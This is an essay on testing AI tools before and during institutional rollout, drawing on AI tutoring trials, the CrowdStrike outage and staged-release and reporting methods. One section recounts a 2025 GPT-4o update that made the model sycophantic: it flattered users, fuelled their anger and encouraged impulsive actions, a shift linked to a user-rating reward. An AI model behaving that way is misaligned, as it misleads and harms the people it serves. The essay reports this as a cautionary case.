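| Failure rate | Chance that a pilot of 3,000 uses sees one | Failures in a full rollout of 250,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 2,500 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 250 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 25 a day |
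| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 1 every four days |

A pilot can therefore find common failures cheaply, but it will often miss rare ones. Even after 3,000 uses without a mistake, the department's chatbot could still be making mistakes at a rate just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost 250 a day once everybody had it.

A pilot with a hundred staff would reach 3,000 uses in three days, while the whole department would reach that number in about six minutes of an eight-hour day. For common mistakes that people notice at once, a pilot would delay adoption by a few days and prevent thousands of failures.

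In practice, a pilot will be less likely to reveal a mistake than the table shows, because staff have to notice it. If they recognise only one mistake in ten, a pilot of 3,000 uses has a 26% chance of revealing a mistake that happens once in 1,000 uses, and the department would need 30,000 uses to raise that chance to 95%. After a full rollout, staff would notice 25 mistakes a day, but 25 different people might each assume that theirs was a one-off.

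The formula also assumes that the pilot's uses resemble everyone else's. If 30 enthusiasts account for all 3,000 uses and mostly draft emails, the department learns little about how well the chatbot summarises benefit claims.

### Harms that only a comparison can show

A student who asks a chatbot for an explanation may get a correct one and still learn less than she would have by struggling with the problem. Neither she nor her lecturer would have an error to report. The harm would show up only in a comparison between students with the chatbot and similar students without it.

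Researchers reported several trials of this kind in 2026. They gave the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini chatbot feature that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led these lessons, with pupils working in pairs.

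Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the trial is stronger evidence that the lessons helped than of how much they helped. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

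For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils used it in the school's existing daily sessions for those who were behind. The other year groups had their usual sessions, which in most schools also included some practice software.

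Pupils assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, close to the gain expected from earlier studies for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, at least once, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. When pupils made mistakes in an exercise session, they messaged it only 17% of the time.

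If the district had given every pupil Khanmigo without a trial, its managers would have seen that nearly everyone had tried it and that scores were rising. They could easily have credited the tutor with gains that probably came from regular practice. The programme may still have been worth buying, at about $15 per pupil per year.

### Maryland's trial before full access

Unlike California State University, the University of Maryland ran a trial before deciding whether to give everyone its chatbot. Maryland built the chatbot, a study assistant, on OpenAI's GPT-4o model to answer questions from the course materials an instructor selects. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

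An informal pilot had already taken place in a few dozen classes. The official who oversaw it said in the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that "the anecdotal reports have been pretty good" and that the university now wanted to measure how well the assistant worked.

In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses, which had 2,379 students between them (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all the courses the gap was 0.29, which is less certain. Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than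 twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to university.

Rice and the official who ran the first pilot are among the paper's authors, so the bad news came partly from people with an interest in the assistant's success. But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. The others left it on the default setting, which answers directly.

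A tool that few students used should not have lowered average grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If 15% of the students had accounted for the whole loss, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the results held even for students who never used the assistant.

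Something other than direct use must therefore explain most of the gap. An official chatbot may have encouraged students to use other chatbots, or instructors who had it may have run their courses differently. Chance is also a serious possibility, because there were only 30 instructors and they differ in how they teach and grade. Bartanen is right that the trial does not establish that the assistant itself harmed learning. It does show that few students wanted it as the university had set it up, which is useful to know before offering it to 40,000 people. Maryland kept the assistant and now advises instructors to use it as a supplement to course materials and office hours.

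Another trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that classes whose instructors designed their own uses of AI did 0.32 standard deviations better than classes without them, though the interval is again wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers mostly used supervised paper exams, where students could not get help from AI. AI seems able to help or hinder learning depending on how teachers use it, so a university cannot safely assume that another university's result will apply to its own courses.

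### What happens when everyone has access

Once an institution gives everyone a tool, it can still compare results before and after, or compare frequent users with people who rarely use it. Both comparisons are weaker than a pilot that compares people who have the tool with similar people who don't. Results can change from year to year because of a new exam or a different intake, and frequent users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the tool.

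Barshay reports that about 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less. Barshay notes that the more frequent users may have been more motivated to begin with. The organisation that commissioned the study now hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

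An institution that skips a pilot and gives everyone a tool can still run trials of how to use it, as California State University could with its courses. But it will find it much harder to learn whether students would have done better without the tool, because it has no group without it to compare them with.

### Tasks that the pilot never included

A reading program does much the same thing in its second year as in its first, but people keep finding new uses for a chatbot. Suppose a department's chatbot always gets one task wrong, and that task makes up 1 in 10,000 uses. A pilot of 3,000 uses has only a 26% chance of including the task. The chatbot could pass the pilot without a failure and then get the task wrong for everyone who needs it.

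A similar failure occurred in July 2024, when an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed customers' computers. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software was written to use 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. In the tests and the first few updates that relied on this part, CrowdStrike had set the 21st item to accept any value, so the software never had to read it. The 19 July update was the first to require a particular value there, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing item.

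The fault had been in CrowdStrike's software since February, through a stress test and four successful updates. Failure was almost impossible with the kinds of update the company had already tried and almost certain with the new kind, so more updates of the old kinds would not have revealed the fault. Similarly, a chatbot's good record on emails is weak evidence that it will do well on medical notes.

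### Updates that make the evidence out of date

A pilot tests a particular version of a product, but the company that runs a chatbot can replace the model during the trial or the day after it ends. In Sierra Leone, pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the result is an average over two models. Google and Fab AI defend this as realistic, because any classroom would have got the new model too. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how much pupils used it.

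In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before launch the model did well on automated tests, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were part of an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given a new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the other results were good.

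OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Like a pilot, the A/B test was small and its result influenced the launch. It missed the model's sycophancy because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger test with the same measure would probably have been just as favourable. OpenAI thinks the training had a similar weakness. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the influence of the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

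OpenAI also did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a university that ran a careful trial over a 15-week term would probably have ended it with a different model from the one it started with.

### One fault in many places

If a hundred schools all use the same model, a bad update can affect all of them on the same day, whereas a bad fault would affect only one school if each used a different product. The average number of schools affected may be no higher with a shared product. For example, if each product has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, an average of one school in a hundred will be affected either way. But with a shared product, there is a 1% chance that every school is affected and no neighbouring school can help.

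The CrowdStrike update shows how quickly a shared fault can spread. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the update did not repair those devices. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were back online.

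CrowdStrike already had a way to avoid this. It released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered for early access, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike classed the July update as configuration data instead of code, and it sent such updates to every customer at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The way CrowdStrike released the update depended more on its category than on its risk, much as happened when VA treated its chatbots as search engines.

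One clear advantage of a shared model is that the company can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI reversed its update within about a day. If a hundred schools had each used a different faulty product, each product would have needed its own repair, and some schools might never have noticed the fault.

A shared fault can also be harder for outsiders to detect. If every school in a region adopts the same AI tutor in the same term and results fall slightly everywhere, no school stands out. Researchers would have to notice that the whole region was doing worse than expected and then work out why.

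### Drawing lots for who goes first

Many institutions can't give everyone a tool on the same day. Los Angeles equipped 47 schools first, and California State University's campuses chose their own start dates. If officials had set the order at random, the later groups would have served as a comparison at little extra cost. UW Health introduced its AI scribe this way.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) shows what a university can learn this way. Researchers randomly gave 75 students earlier access than 78 others to an AI system that helps with mathematical proofs. While only the first group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, the first group averaged 70.0 and the second 71.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An instructor who had looked only at homework would have concluded that the system was working, but the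 exam results were no evidence that the students had learned more.

Choosing by lottery has drawbacks. Managers would usually prefer to start with keen departments, or with all the offices in one building so they can train people together. A lottery may pick a department that is short of staff or has a reluctant head. It also has to include enough groups to detect a small effect. The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classes, but its estimate still had a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations either way, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Tennessee.

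The comparison also ends when the last group gets the tool, so if that happens after one term, the institution learns only about that term. People waiting for the tool can use free chatbots, as at California State University, so the trial measures only what the official tool adds.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The people running a staged rollout usually want it to succeed. VA, for example, kept rolling out its record system even after its senior leaders knew that the system had harmed patients in Spokane. An institution can make stopping easier by writing down beforehand what result would pause the rollout and who must act on it.

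Suppose a hospital will accept one serious error in every 1,000 AI-drafted notes. At that rate, it should expect about three errors in a first stage of 3,000 notes, and it decides to pause if staff find eight or more. If the true rate is acceptable, the hospital will pause by mistake only about 1% of the time. If the rate is five times as high, the hospital will pause 98% of the time, but if it is only twice as high, the hospital will pause about a quarter of the time. Pausing at fewer errors would catch the doubled rate more often but cause more false alarms.

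Each later stage can be larger. A second stage covering 30,000 notes has a 95% chance of revealing an error that happens once in 10,000 notes, which the first stage would probably have missed. Staff would see about three such errors before the rest of the hospital started using the tool.

A fixed rule for stopping a rollout can raise false alarms, take up staff time in checking notes, and embarrass a leader who has announced the project. That embarrassment may be the largest obstacle. The rule also covers only the faults that somebody thought to count. OpenAI would have passed a rule based on its A/B test, and it has since committed to blocking launches based on testers' doubts even when the numbers look good. A hospital could likewise let a few senior nurses or doctors pause a rollout without having to prove their case first.

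### Reporting rare failures

No affordable pilot is large enough to reliably catch a failure that happens once in a million uses, because a 95% chance of seeing it even once takes about three million uses. A hospital whose staff use a chatbot 1,000 times a day would see such a failure about once every three years and would probably treat it as a one-off. If 250 hospitals with the same usage sent reports to one place, together they would see a case about every four days.

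The system would still work if people reported only some of the failures. If they reported one in ten, the 250 hospitals together would produce a report about every 40 days, and someone might recognise a pattern within a few months. A single hospital that also reported one in ten would send a report about once in 27 years.

Reporting takes staff time, and someone has to sort real faults from misunderstandings. Staff may fear that a report will get them into trouble, since institutions usually hold users responsible for checking a chatbot's work. Vendors may not want customers to compare notes. Reports can identify a fault without showing how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. They also miss slow harms, since a student who learns less has no incident to report.

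### Testing again after updates

An institution can keep a fixed set of test cases, such as invented consultations with the facts a correct note must include, and run them whenever the model changes. If the new model gets all 300 cases in a set right, its failure rate on cases like these is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases with no failures. Retesting can catch a large decline, but it will miss many small ones.

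Staff have to write the test cases, add new ones as people find new uses, and score the answers after each update, perhaps five times a year if updates come as often as GPT-4o's did. They also need to know when an update has happened. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. CrowdStrike now publishes notes on this kind of update and lets customers choose when and where to install it. Buyers of AI tools could ask for both in their contracts.

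CrowdStrike's rapid updates exist to detect new kinds of attack, so a customer that waits a week to install them is less protected during that week. After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike still chose to release them in stages, starting with a small group and checking for problems before moving to larger ones. A first stage of even a few hours would probably have been enough to catch the faulty update, because computers crashed almost as soon as they received it.

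### The harm done by waiting

Every remedy that slows a rollout also delays its benefits. If the estimate from Sierra Leone is right, the classes without Gemini missed a gain that Google and Fab AI equate with more than a year of ordinary progress. A government that spent two years on further trials would withhold that gain from two more year groups. A hospital warning system that works could save patients during the months a committee spends studying it.

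The better the existing evidence that a tool works, the stronger the objection that a pilot delays its benefits. Before the Maryland trial, officials could not have said whether students would lose anything by waiting for the assistant. Delay also does less harm when people can use a free chatbot while they wait.

The length of the delay should depend on what the institution is looking for. A few days and a few thousand uses are enough to find common faults that people notice at once. Measuring effects on learning takes at least several weeks and a comparison group. Google and Fab AI argue for short trials like theirs because schools are making these decisions now. A small pilot is unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million failure even if it runs longer, so an institution would do better to spend the money on reporting.

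Maryland's trial took one semester. About 85% of the students who had the assistant never opened it, so the students who had to wait probably missed very little.
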